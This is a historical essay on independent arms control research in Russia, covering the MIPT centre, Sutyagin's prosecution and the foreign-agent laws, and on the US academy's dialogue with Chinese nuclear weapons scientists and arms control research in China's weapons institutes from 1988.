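The arrangement depended on a few people with access to Gorbachev. By late 1989 Velikhov was running the Kurchatov Institute and sitting on the party's Central Committee, Sagdeev was campaigning for reform of the Academy, and neither had much time for arms control. That September their committee helped run an eight-day school for 24 Soviet physics students, together with young researchers from the United States, Britain and China. The MacArthur Foundation said Soviet students could apply for its fellowships, and several American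 universities offered to host them. An independent research centre in Moscow later took up the work, but it lacked Velikhov's direct access to Gorbachev.

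## Independent arms control research in Moscow and the laws that closed in on it

The research centre that took up the work of Velikhov's committee belonged to the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), the elite technical university that had hosted the 1989 school. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014) calls it the first independent arms control research centre in Russia. American foundations funded much of its work. In 1999 Russian security officers seized its best-known book and arrested one of the co-authors, who spent almost 11 years in custody. Later laws drove out or banned many of the foreign organisations that funded such research or gave Russian experts a place to publish it.

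### From summer school to research centre

The school began because von Hippel and Sagdeev worried that few young Soviet scientists knew anything about arms control. Senior participants did most of the talking in 1989, but at the second symposium, in Princeton in August 1990, everyone had to present their own research. The organisers also added energy and the environment as topics at the Russians' request. By the summer of 1991 MIPT had a Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, which hosted the third symposium. Its director, Anatoli Diakov, was a laser physicist who had started working on disarmament in 1989.

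The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, helped raise money for the symposiums from 1992, so it had some stake in the centre's reputation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) makes a similar claim for the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank founded in 1994, calling it the first Russian forum for open discussion of nuclear security after the Cold War.

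The MIPT group's first large project was translating a 1988 reference book on Soviet nuclear weapons published by the NRDC, the American group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Pavel Podvig, then a young researcher at the centre, edited the Russian version, and the NRDC paid for it. The translation appeared in Moscow in 1992. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *About the project*, it was the first openly available book in Russian to describe the Soviet arsenal.

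Even officials had trouble getting such information. During the Reagan years, von Hippel used to bring the Soviet foreign ministry copies of the Pentagon's annual report on Soviet forces. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, one diplomat there exclaimed that the Ministry of Defence did not let his ministry have such material.

In 1996 Podvig and six colleagues began a book based on Russian sources. Three of the six came from outside the centre: Oleg Bukharin of Princeton, and Boris Zhelezov and Igor Sutyagin of the USA and Canada Institute, a state think tank in Moscow. The Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the John Merck Fund, all American foundations, supported the research. The book came out in Moscow in November 1998, and MIT Press published an updated English edition, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in 2001. It describes the arsenal system by system and covers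 the weapons industry, nuclear planning and the chain of command. By the project's own account, the Russian military and the atomic energy ministry were among its keenest readers.

### How far away can one submarine hear another?

The centre also did original technical work. Eugene Miasnikov, who joined in 1992, had written his doctoral thesis on how laser light travels through sea water. In *Can Russian strategic submarines survive at sea?*, Miasnikov (1994) examined a problem raised by the START treaties, which would make Russia rely more on submarine missiles and less on land-based missiles and bombers. A missile submarine deters an attack only if the enemy cannot find it. If American attack submarines could secretly follow every Russian missile submarine, they could sink the whole fleet at the start of a war, and deep arms cuts would be dangerous for Russia.

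The hunter in this problem uses passive sonar, which only listens and so does not give away its position. To find the greatest range at which it can hear its target, an analyst starts with the noise that the target makes at a given frequency, measured one metre away. The sound weakens as it travels, and at some distance it disappears into the background noise of the sea. An array of underwater microphones can extend the range by listening in one direction and shutting out noise from the others. In decibels, the largest loss that still allows detection is:

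allowable loss = target noise − sea noise + array gain − required margin

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the target's noise is 120 decibels, the sea's is 70, the array gains 20, and the operator needs a margin of 10. The allowable loss is then 60 decibels. In deep open water, where sound spreads in all directions, the loss is roughly 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres, so the operator can detect the target from about 1,000 metres. If engineers make the target 10 decibels quieter, the range falls to about 316 metres. Where the surface and the seabed trap the sound, it fades more slowly with distance, and the same 10 decibels can change the range tenfold. The detection range therefore depends on the place and the weather as well as on the submarine.

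Miasnikov used open technical literature to estimate upper limits on these ranges. A year later, he refined the calculation in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* and upheld his main conclusion that American attack submarines could not secretly and continuously track all of Russia's missile submarines with existing technology. He added that attempts to do so could end in a collision. He had already published an analysis of a submarine collision off Murmansk.

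A Russian captain who suspected that he was being followed could also fight back. *Ballistic boats seen as peacekeepers*, a press account of the research, reports Miasnikov's argument that a depth charge would disturb the water enough to blind the follower's sensors for hours, and that a small nuclear explosion would do so for days.

The data are the weak point, because navies keep the noise of their submarines secret and, as the example shows, an error of 10 decibels matters a great deal. Calculating an upper limit reduces the need to know how good American sonar is, but the analyst still needs a figure for the Russian submarine's noise level.

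### What independence meant

The centre's researchers worked without classified data. For the reference book, they used published sources and approved interviews with people in the military and the nuclear industry, according to *The return of big brother* (Times Higher Education, 2002). Podvig told the magazine that they could not have given away secrets because "we had no idea what those secrets were".

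The researchers relied on foreign money but did not follow Washington's views. In 1994 Podvig argued in a Moscow newspaper that Russia should reject the changes the United States was proposing to the 1972 missile defence treaty. They were just as ready to criticise their own government. In March 2002 Podvig, Diakov, Miasnikov and Timur Kadyshev asked in *Izvestia* why Russia wanted a new arms treaty with no substance. In the early 1980s, Soviet scientists had needed a censor's approval to publish on such matters.

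The group had some access to officials. In April 1995 it held a seminar on Russia's plutonium stocks with the defence and environment committees of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. In 2002 a veteran of the INF and START negotiations published comments on one of its articles. But nobody at the centre had a patron like Gorbachev, and a seminar with parliamentary committees gave the researchers no direct say in Kremlin decisions. They could inform officials and the public, but there is little sign that they changed policy.

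### The security service and Igor Sutyagin

In October 1999 the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, seized all undistributed copies of the reference book and claimed that it contained state secrets. Officers searched Podvig's flat and offices and arrested Sutyagin, who had written the chapter on strategic defence. The FSB returned the books, computers and papers in May 2002, which Podvig's group took as an admission that the claim was groundless.

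Sutyagin's case went very differently. He had worked at the USA and Canada Institute since 1989 and supplemented his salary with freelance work, some of it for a British consultancy called Alternative Futures. The FSB said the firm was a front for American military intelligence and charged him with treason. Sutyagin answered that he had a legal contract and had used only public sources. According to Human Rights Watch's *Case Study*, investigators accused him of supplying material on 36 topics, and he said 28 of them were too vague for him to tell what he was supposed to have handed over.

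Experts from the Ministry of Defence used the ministry's Decree No. 055 to decide what was secret, but the decree was itself secret. Sutyagin had never held a security clearance, and neither he nor the court was allowed to see it. A researcher in his position therefore could not know in advance which facts to avoid. Some officials thought that using open sources was no defence anyway. The governor of the region where he was first tried said that analysing strategic information and selling it abroad was a crime even if all of it had been published.

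In December 2001 the regional court found the indictment too vague for Sutyagin to defend himself against. It also noted that the ministry's experts had not checked whether some of the material came from English-language publications, as he claimed. But it returned the case to the FSB and left him in jail. According to the American Physical Society, a Moscow jury convicted him in April 2004 after the judge had in effect told the jurors to disregard the open-source defence. Expatica reported that his 15-year sentence was the longest for espionage since Soviet times.

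The case was a problem for other researchers whether or not the consultancy was a front, because the court punished Sutyagin without testing whether he had given it anything secret. Valentin Danilov, a physicist whom a court had recently acquitted of selling secrets to China, told Times Higher Education that Sutyagin might technically have broken Russia's arcane secrecy rules. If so, many of his colleagues could have too.

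Putin refused to pardon Sutyagin in 2007 because Sutyagin would not admit guilt. In July 2010 Russia released him and three others in exchange for ten Russian agents caught in the United States. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that he had to sign a confession first, and did so only after officials told him that the others' release depended on it. He still maintained his innocence. The authorities deported him to Britain without a copy of his pardon, and he feared they would arrest him if he went home.

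According to Human Rights Watch, the FSB acted against other scientists in 1999, accusing one of planning to pass a map of a submarine base to a foreign organisation and charging another over an acoustic device he had sent to China. Foreign visits to the nuclear weapons institutes almost stopped after Putin came to power. When von Hippel went to the closed city of Sarov in September 2000 to see a nonproliferation centre he had helped set up with MacArthur Foundation money, a guard watched his bedroom door all night.

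The MIPT centre kept working after the searches. The John Merck Fund's *Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies* (2000) records a new grant in February 2000, four months after they took place. In June 2001, *U.S.-Russian Relations in Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Diakov, Romashkin and colleagues, 2001) described the state of the talks for Russian readers. But Sutyagin's imprisonment prompted Podvig, the centre's best-known author, to take a research post at Princeton, which left him much less time for the centre.

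### Foreign agents and undesirable organisations

A 2012 law required non-governmental organisations to register themselves as "foreign agents" if they received foreign money and engaged in political activity. They could still accept foreign grants, but the term suggests espionage in Russian. In 2014 the Justice Ministry added the PIR Center to the list, as The Moscow Times reported in *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to 'Foreign Agents' List*. The label was especially awkward for an arms control institute, which needs officials to be willing to talk to it.

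The MIPT centre was part of a state university, not a separate organisation, so the law probably affected it mainly through its partners. Its work would still have fitted the definition, because the John Merck Fund had given it money for "research, analysis and advocacy", which combined foreign funding with an attempt to influence policy.

A law of May 2015 went further and let prosecutors ban a foreign organisation from Russia as "undesirable". Russians who deal with a banned organisation face a fine for a first offence and possibly prison for a second (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). A researcher who accepts a grant from a banned foundation, or helps to run its projects, takes a personal risk. China passed its own law on foreign organisations the following year.

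The MacArthur Foundation helped to pay for the seismic stations in 1986 and later offered fellowships to young Soviet physicists. In July 2015 the upper house of the Russian parliament put the foundation on a list of foreign organisations that it wanted prosecutors to investigate. The foundation closed its Moscow office that month, before the state had used the new law to formally ban it. Russian arms control researchers lost one of their most important sources of money.

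Miasnikov became director of the MIPT centre in 2011. He left in 2016 and has since worked as an independent expert, according to armscontrol.ru's *Eugene Miasnikov, Ph.D*. The timing fits the loss of foreign funders, but his published biography gives no reason for his departure, and the two may be unrelated. It is unclear how much research the centre has done since then.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

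On 8 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Justice Ministry shut the Carnegie Moscow Center, citing unspecified violations of Russian law. Diakov and Miasnikov had written chapters for its books, and Miasnikov had lectured there as late as 2015. Some analysts left the country, but others, such as Carnegie's Andrei Kolesnikov, told The Moscow Times (2022) they would stay. The authorities also reprimanded senior foreign policy experts who had called for an end to the fighting, according to *Kremlin Censors Independent Voices on Foreign Affairs* (Kimball, 2022).

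Since December 2022 the state has been able to label people and organisations foreign agents for being under "foreign influence", even if they have received no foreign money. The amended law also bars foreign agents from any state support. In January 2023 the Moscow authorities used it to evict the Sakharov Center from its premises, including Sakharov's former apartment, according to RFE/RL's *Sakharov Center Says It's Being Evicted From Moscow Premises*.

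Prosecutors have also used the 2015 law against other organizations, banning the American-backed Andrei Sakharov Foundation in January 2023. In July 2025 the Justice Ministry listed the Andrei Sakharov Institute in Paris as undesirable. The institute's aims included expert discussion of how to reduce the nuclear threat, according to Meduza's *Russia bans Andrei Sakharov Institute as ‘undesirable’ organization* (2025). Another banned group had helped scientists at risk of persecution find posts elsewhere.

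The PIR Center still operates in Moscow. It lists projects for 2025–2026 on strategic stability and arms control, along with "New Ideas for Russian Foreign Policy" and a study of the nonproliferation treaty and Russia's interests. An expert there can still study arms control, though the project titles suggest that it helps to present the work as a service to the state.

Americans have also become warier of contact. In July 2026 the Pentagon put 33 Russian institutions, including Moscow State University and Velikhov's old Kurchatov Institute, on a list of foreign research bodies it considers a threat to national security, according to RFE/RL's *Пентагон признал 33 российских вуза и НИИ угрозой нацбезопасности США* (2026).

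### Would Russian money have protected them?

Foreign money made these researchers easier to attack. It was one of the two conditions for the foreign-agent label, and the state could cut off funding for a whole field by frightening away a few foundations. Their defenders can reply that they had no other source of funding. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) notes that almost all money for science in Soviet times came from the central government. The government had no tradition of paying outsiders to question its nuclear policy.

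Velikhov had tried to fill the gap in 1988 by starting a Moscow-based foundation with grants from American foundations and the Soviet Peace Fund. Its American board members resigned a couple of years later because they believed one of its managers was corrupt and Velikhov would not dismiss him.

The Russian state did fund some research. It paid Sutyagin's salary, and his institute had studied American policy for decades. But Russia lacked money for arms control research that the state did not control. Sutyagin's salary was too small, so he took the foreign work that led to his arrest.

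Private Russian funding came later. In 2002 the telecommunications entrepreneur Dmitry Zimin created the Dynasty Foundation, which became the country's largest private funder of physics research. It supported basic science and education, not arms control. The Justice Ministry still declared it a foreign agent in 2015, partly because Zimin kept his money abroad, and its board voted to close it, as Physics Today's *Private Russian science foundation to be dissolved* (2015) reports. A Russian donor who funded research on nuclear weapons would hardly have been safer.

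A state salary did not guarantee safety either. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Valery Golubkin, a 71-year-old MIPT professor who also worked at a state aerodynamics institute, to 12 years for treason, according to The Insider. Several scientists interviewed for the Free Russia Foundation's *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* said that little had changed for colleagues in civilian fields who had no access to secrets, but that military and dual-use research had always been a special case. Arms control researchers study missiles, warheads and submarines, though they may never see a secret document. The FSB used secrecy law against them in 1999, 13 years before the first of the laws on foreign money, and Russian funding would not have prevented that.

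## The American academy's talks with China's bomb designers from 1988

Podvig and Sutyagin studied Russia's nuclear weapons from outside the weapons complex. China had very few such researchers in 1988, so when CISAC looked for a Chinese counterpart, it ended up talking to bomb designers. Its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, met about 30 Chinese scientists in Beijing on 23 May 1988, many of them from the weapons programme. This led to a regular dialogue, which the US National Academies still described as ongoing in 2026. Panofsky believed that the talks helped persuade China to give up its claim to use nuclear explosions for engineering work and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, but the diplomatic record of the four years after that is evidence against this.

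### The collider adviser and his friend

Panofsky was the founding director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and the Chinese government's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing, which was largely inspired by machines at Stanford. T. D. Lee, a Chinese-born physicist at Columbia University who had shared the 1957 Nobel Prize, had recommended him as adviser. Chinese physics had fallen far behind during the Cultural Revolution, and the government valued visitors who could help it catch up, so Panofsky could raise subjects that an ordinary visitor could not.

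Panofsky began cautiously, talking informally about arms control with the physicist Zhou Peiyuan at a Beijing duck restaurant in 1976, according to Wang's Chinese-language article *李政道* (王, 2025). When the US academy later proposed regular talks, the Chinese Academy of Sciences answered that it was a civilian body and not the right partner. Panofsky needed COSTIND, the commission that oversaw China's nuclear weapons complex, and above all Zhu Guangya, its leading nuclear scientist.

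Zhu had been the chief technical organiser of the bomb project since the late 1950s. *朱光亚 一生就做一件事* (武 and 张, 2012), by two journalists on the army's newspaper, quotes him as saying that the main thing he did in his life was make China's nuclear weapons. His first work on arms control was hostile to it. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked him to assess the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and Zhu titled his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the Americans and Soviets had finished nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet tested at all.

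Lee had known Zhu for more than 40 years. In 1946 the Nationalist government sent both men to the United States with their professor, Wu Dayou, to learn how to make atomic bombs. American security rules made that impossible, so they went to university instead. Zhu earned a doctorate at Michigan and returned to China in 1950, but Lee stayed in the United States.

By 1988 Zhu also had a practical reason to talk to Americans. Two years earlier Deng Xiaoping had overruled the leaders of the weapons programme and ended Chinese tests in the atmosphere. Zhu and his colleagues expected Washington to press next for a ban on all tests. Wang suggests that they wanted to know what was coming, since it would eventually affect their work. The US government was interested too, and Wang writes in an essay for the American Physical Society that it knew of and approved Panofsky's approach to the Chinese.

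### Lunch with Zhu Guangya

Frank Press, the president of the US academy, arranged the May meeting with his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Guangzhao, who had once worked on nuclear weapons. Panofsky called the guest list "somewhat frightening" in his diary. The list included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, who had planned many of the nuclear tests. The only other American there was Oren Schlein, an undergraduate at Nanjing University whom Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

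Panofsky argued that arms control already served China, because the 1972 treaty on missile defence stopped the superpowers from building defences against China's small nuclear force. He added that if they cut their arsenals by more than three-quarters, as China had urged, China would have to accept limits too.

The Chinese speakers mostly explained official policy, but one said that China would prefer a "quota" test ban, which would allow each nuclear state a limited number of tests, because it still needed to check that its weapons were reliable. Panofsky mentioned this at the American embassy the next day and found that Ambassador Winston Lord and his staff had never heard of the idea.

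Zhu did not attend, and nobody else could promise a second meeting. During the lunch break, Lee found Zhu's assistant, Zou Yunhua, and stood beside her while she phoned to ask whether Zhu could come that afternoon. His secretary said he was too busy. Lee then told her to invite Zhu to a meal, saying he would certainly accept.

On 24 May Zhu had lunch with Panofsky, Lee and Lee's wife. Zhu warned that setting up a Chinese committee involved some "political sensitivity", but promised, "I will do my best." Lee then gave a dinner for Zhu and several Chinese disarmament specialists, and in June he wrote to ask Zhu whether the two sides could meet in October.

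### Who decided what the Chinese scientists said

Zhu had to get clearance for the talks from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He then sent a small team to meet the Americans in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988. Every night the team reported to him, and he suggested which questions to ask and which opinions to express. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part in the talks and later headed the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, described this process in 2012.

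Panofsky does not seem to have known this. At the closing banquet he sat next to Zhu and began to describe the discussions. Zhu, who had presumably heard it all from his own team, showed no interest in the details, and they turned to physics. At the end of the evening Zhu told Panofsky that the talks should continue, with more Chinese participants, including some social scientists.

The American delegation also had close ties to its government. Lew Allen had been chief of staff of the US Air Force, and Michael May had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory. State Department officials briefed the group before it left. But the Americans could criticise their government's policy, as Panofsky had done in May. Wang's account contains no evidence that officials chose the delegation's questions.

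One of the Chinese scientists had pointed out the difference at the May meeting, saying that if the Chinese side took government money, its members would not be speaking as independent scientists, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky replied that the Americans were used to such differences from their Soviet talks. He thought informal discussions were still worth having if the scientists could brief their governments afterwards.

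Zhu later declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research. This spared the group the suspicion that Russian researchers faced for taking foreign grants, but it left Chinese experts dependent on the state for their research money as well as their salaries.

State control also made individual remarks harder to interpret. Officially, China would join arms control talks only after the superpowers made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In October several people told the Americans in private that China had softened these conditions considerably. They may have been speaking candidly, or Zhu may have wanted them to pass on the message.

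The arrangement had one clear advantage for the Americans, because their arguments reached the head of China's weapons science the same night.

### Why a 10-kiloton limit would change little

The October talks covered weapons in space, deep cuts, regional stability and limits on testing. Lord had warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with formal papers to avoid discussion, and it did prove difficult to keep a discussion going. May thought the Chinese proposals fairly idealistic and noted that his hosts were not ready to discuss numbers, which he considered normal for a first meeting.

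Hu Side thought there was little value in lowering the existing 150-kiloton ceiling on underground tests step by step, even to 10 kilotons, because of the way hydrogen bombs work. They have two stages. The first, the primary, is a fission bomb whose energy compresses and ignites the second, which usually produces most of the yield. Hu said that the primary was the major problem for designers, and that it usually yields less than 10 kilotons.

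A hypothetical new warhead might have an 8-kiloton primary and a total yield of 300 kilotons. Under the 150-kiloton ceiling, its designers already could not test it at full power. If the ceiling fell to 10 kilotons, they could still test the primary at full power and would lose only the tests in which the second stage adds a substantial yield. Hu added that even a 1-kiloton limit would permit some experiments.

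He wanted the superpowers to limit themselves instead to one, two or three tests a year. This would have avoided the disputes over yield that followed Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, because monitors would only have had to count explosions, though they would still have had to detect the small ones.

Hu's technical argument was sound, but it also suited his government. China tested far less often than the United States or the Soviet Union, so a quota could have cut their programmes sharply without affecting China's.

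### After Tiananmen

The Chinese government's violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 interrupted the exchange. The next meeting was due in the United States in 1989 or 1990, but the two sides did not meet again until October 1991.

Lee tried to restart the talks by writing to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had run the nuclear weapons programme and still had influence. In 2019 Wang presented this letter as part of Lee's efforts in 1988, but his Chinese article dates it to 19 October 1989. By then Lee was doing more than vouching for a friend. He told Nie that Panofsky was willing to work in Beijing while the West was boycotting China, and that his visit could help change the minds of other leading American scientists. He also asked Nie to help Zhu become a formal member of the Chinese side.

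Panofsky apparently did not go to China that year. But on 24 April 1990, the Chinese government approved continuing consultations between the two countries' scientists through an unofficial channel. CSGAC was formed in 1991, with Zhu as chairman. COSTIND sponsored the group at first and later handed this role to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, a nominally non-governmental body. Wang thinks Lee's letter may have helped, but he cannot show that it did.

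Zhu took the new group to Irvine, California, in October 1991, on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He told the Americans that nuclear weapons play a major role in deterrence because they are so destructive, but that their military significance "has been exaggerated". Citing a CISAC report, he argued that all nuclear powers should agree to use the weapons only to deter others from using them, and then gradually pledge never to use them first.

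Countries that accepted this view would need only enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back. American policy went further and also threatened the use of nuclear weapons if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe with conventional forces. Panofsky had told the Chinese in 1988 that American doctrine was driving up the number of weapons, and that he hoped the United States could eventually adopt a no-first-use policy too.

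Wang sees the Irvine speech as evidence that a bomb maker had become an advocate of arms control. But Zhu was asking other countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, as China had done since its first test in 1964. He also continued to work for the arsenal, and helped persuade his government to speed up its underground tests before a test ban could stop them.

A paper that Zhu co-wrote in 1992 may be better evidence of his own views. He warned that a new kind of weapon usually starts a new round of the arms race, and that people tend to glorify it early in its development. He wanted scientists to assess the weapon's real capabilities and tell decision makers when countermeasures would make it pointless. These arguments went well beyond repeating the no-first-use pledge, although they do not show that Panofsky had influenced him.

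### Explosions for oil wells and canals

CISAC's clearest attempt to change a Chinese policy concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which use nuclear devices for jobs such as digging canals or getting more oil out of the ground. These explosions complicate arms control because the devices are essentially the same as bombs. India, for example, described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion.

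To persuade China to give up the idea, the Americans cited the failure of the American and Soviet programmes. He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist who had worked on China's bombs, was one of their main opponents. He also disagreed with Panofsky about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Panofsky distrusted any country that wanted to reprocess fuel, because reprocessing brings a country closer to nuclear weapons and yields little extra fuel for its cost. He Zuoxiu later said that Panofsky also wanted to protect the market for American nuclear fuel.

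After a meeting of Chinese and Russian experts, He Zuoxiu argued for peaceful nuclear explosions in an article, *关于利用核爆炸于和平建设的建议* (何). He wrote that both sides considered such explosions proven for producing oil, stopping well blowouts and opening up mineral deposits. The Chinese experts also proposed a power station that would run on small explosions deep underground. He Zuoxiu thought nuclear blasting could help build an enormous dam and canal system to carry water from Tibet to China's dry northwest.

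He Zuoxiu also had an answer to radioactive pollution. Weapon designers have to make bombs small and light enough for missiles to carry, but an engineering device can be as heavy as necessary. He argued that this would let designers greatly reduce the contamination, or even avoid it. He was still unconvinced when he wrote the article, which must have been at least three years after Panofsky's first meeting with the Chinese group, because it refers to the former Soviet Union.

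He Zuoxiu eventually changed his mind. In interviews in 2014 and 2016, he said that Panofsky had not persuaded him and that he had realised for himself that the pollution would be unacceptable. Panofsky believed that discussing the costs and benefits had changed He Zuoxiu's mind. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since environmental damage was one reason the superpowers had abandoned their own programmes, and CISAC cited those failures. But He Zuoxiu is the best witness to his own reasoning, and no record from the talks contradicts him.

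The Chinese government's behaviour is stronger evidence against Panofsky's view that the talks helped China drop its objection to a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions and join the NPT in 1992. The NPT did not require China, as a recognised nuclear weapon state, to renounce such explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations published by the UN disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows that China was still defending them at the 1995 NPT conference, where its diplomats pointed out that the treaty itself provides for their possible benefits. Australia responded with a paper stating that nobody had demonstrated any such benefits, and 41 other states quickly co-sponsored it.

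The same dispute arose in the test ban talks in Geneva. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. Almost every other delegation disagreed. Early in 1996 Russia and Iran suggested ways to keep the option open under strict conditions. Several countries were briefly interested but backed away after independent experts warned that weapons laboratories could use such a clause to justify designing new devices. India made China's position more awkward by proposing that any country that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, as India said it had, should have the same right.

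On 6 June 1996 Sha said that China would accept "a temporary ban" so that negotiators could finish the treaty on time. Canada then helped him find a face-saving compromise. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful ones. Every country present would have to agree, and then agree again at a separate conference to amend the treaty.

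If CISAC had persuaded the Chinese government by 1992, Chinese diplomats would probably not have defended peaceful explosions for another four years. In an interview published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (2016), Sha gave a different reason for joining the NPT, saying that China changed its position "because the trend was very clear". UNIDIR reports that most delegates in Geneva at first thought China's demand was a bargaining chip. If they were right, the technical merits of peaceful explosions may never have mattered much to Beijing.

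The talks could still have made the concession easier by convincing Chinese weapons scientists that they were losing nothing of value. Zhu's assistant Zou, who had studied arms control with Panofsky at Stanford, later wrote a report on the negotiations for the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The summary of *China and the CTBT Negotiations* identifies two issues on which China held firm towards the end: abuse of on-site inspections, and which countries had to join before the treaty took effect. It does not mention peaceful explosions. Perhaps the weapons establishment no longer cared about them, or Zou preferred not to dwell on a point China had lost.

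Historians could settle the question if they had Zhu's reports to the Central Military Commission and the papers behind the decision of June 1996. They would need to see whether officials used CISAC's arguments, and did so before China found itself isolated in Geneva. Wang could not consult such papers because of China's archival restrictions, so for the Chinese side he relied largely on memorial essays and biographies written to honour Zhu. CISAC also published no reports of the meetings, because it had promised confidentiality to encourage people to speak freely.

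### The dialogue up to 2026

The two groups met in Beijing in 1992, and the exchange then became routine. Zhu's former student Song Jiashu succeeded him as chairman of CSGAC in 1994, followed by Hu Side in 2000 and Tian Dongfeng in 2016. The contacts helped prepare for cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories in the 1990s. In 2008, the groups published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms.

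Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, wrote in 2014 that the meetings had given each side a deep understanding of the other's attitudes. He also credited them with helping lead China to sign the test ban treaty. The 1988 quota proposal supports the first claim, since the Americans learned of it in the talks. The second claim has the same weakness as Panofsky's belief about peaceful explosions, because it rests only on the word of participants who had no access to the Chinese government's deliberations.

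CISAC now has two dialogues with China, according to the National Academies. One is with the nuclear weapons establishment, with which it has discussed arms control, verification and missiles since 1988. The other includes Chinese military institutes that work on cyber security, and also covers crisis management. The National Academies describe the dialogues as ongoing but do not give the date of the latest meeting. Panofsky could tell his hosts that CISAC took no government money, but the National Academies now list both public and private sponsors.

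Other American groups hold unofficial nuclear talks with the Chinese. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes a round held in July 2025 with Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom. Three months later President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing.

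## Arms control research inside China's nuclear weapons institutes

Hu Side, who told the Americans in 1988 that a 10-kiloton test limit would change little, worked at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM), which designs China's nuclear weapons. During the 1990s, the IAPCM and its parent body, the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), took on much of China's technical research on arms control. Their scientists trained graduate students, held conferences with foreigners and advised the government on the test ban. They also foresaw the ban early enough to secure more nuclear tests before China signed it.

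### How weapons designers took up arms control

Arms control work in China began in the Foreign Ministry. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980, and two years later the ministry set up a disarmament division with about five officials. The army and a defence information centre soon followed, according to Medeiros's dissertation *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which draws on interviews in Beijing. In October 1986 more than 50 Chinese specialists met for the country's first large arms control conference, but nobody from the nuclear weapons institutes presented a paper.

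China's weapons scientists began their own arms control research in the late 1980s, and their technical knowledge quickly gained them influence. Diplomats who propose a limit on the size of nuclear tests need warhead designers to work out which experiments it would still allow. In China, these designers worked for the state weapons programme, and much of their knowledge was secret.

On 14 September 1990 Zhu Guangya held a meeting at COSTIND to increase the number of people studying arms control. Wang thinks he was probably preparing for the Chinese group's trip to California the following year. Zhu also helped make "arms control physics" a new branch of applied physics. The same year, the joint graduate school of CAEP and the IAPCM opened master's and doctoral programmes in "The Physical Dimensions of Arms Control". Only a few students had graduated by 2002, but one of the first doctoral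 graduates, Li Bin, later ran arms control teaching at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Physicists at the IAPCM studied policy questions that depend on technology, such as which explosions a test ban should cover, while CAEP, headquartered in Sichuan province, did more detailed technical studies and built verification equipment. The institutes' programme on science and national security published a volume of arms control papers in 1995.

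Hu later headed CAEP, where he was responsible for both the weapons and the research on limiting them. Du Xiangwan, his chief lieutenant at the IAPCM, had given the Americans a paper on banning weapons in space in October 1988. The paper ended by urging scientists to use their "knowledge and conscience" for peace. Du became a leader of CSGAC, the Chinese group that met with CISAC, and in 1996 he edited a book on the scientific and technical basis of nuclear arms control.

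Both institutes answered to COSTIND until 1998, when the army's new General Armaments Department took over most of the responsibility for them. That department also decides which weapons the army needs, so the arms control researchers worked for the weapons programme's customer.

The institutes also brought foreigners to China. In 1988 the IAPCM and a government research institute held a seminar in Beijing with ISODARCO, a Rome-based school on disarmament and conflict, the first in a regular series. Frank von Hippel helped the IAPCM write the application for the MacArthur Foundation grant that paid for that first seminar. Attendance grew from 58 Chinese and 8 foreigners in 1988 to 97 Chinese and 50 foreigners in 2000. Americans used the meetings to introduce ideas such as de-alerting, which means making missiles slower to launch so that nobody fires them in haste. In 1993 the NRDC, the American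 group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, held a three-day seminar with IAPCM specialists on Chinese views of nuclear testing, shortly before negotiations on a test ban began.

### Testing faster before the ban

By Wang's account, Zhu and his colleagues began to expect a complete test ban in 1986, and won approval for a faster series of underground tests that year and another in 1992. Wang relies here partly on a biography by members of Zhu's family, which may exaggerate Zhu's role. But by 1992 their forecast was coming true, because the US Congress had halted American tests and told the next administration to seek an international ban by 1996.

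The timing was awkward for China. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) explains that the country wanted to replace liquid-fuelled missiles in fixed silos with solid-fuelled missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder for an enemy to destroy. The new missiles needed smaller warheads that produced more energy for their weight. The designers also wanted better protection against accidental detonation, and the government was considering missiles that could each carry several warheads.

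A designer who changes the core of a warhead needs evidence that the new version will work. Countries with long test records can compare the change with earlier explosions, but China's record was short. Gallagher counts 46 Chinese tests by 1996, against 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and 210 by France. Britain had carried out only 45 but had access to American data.

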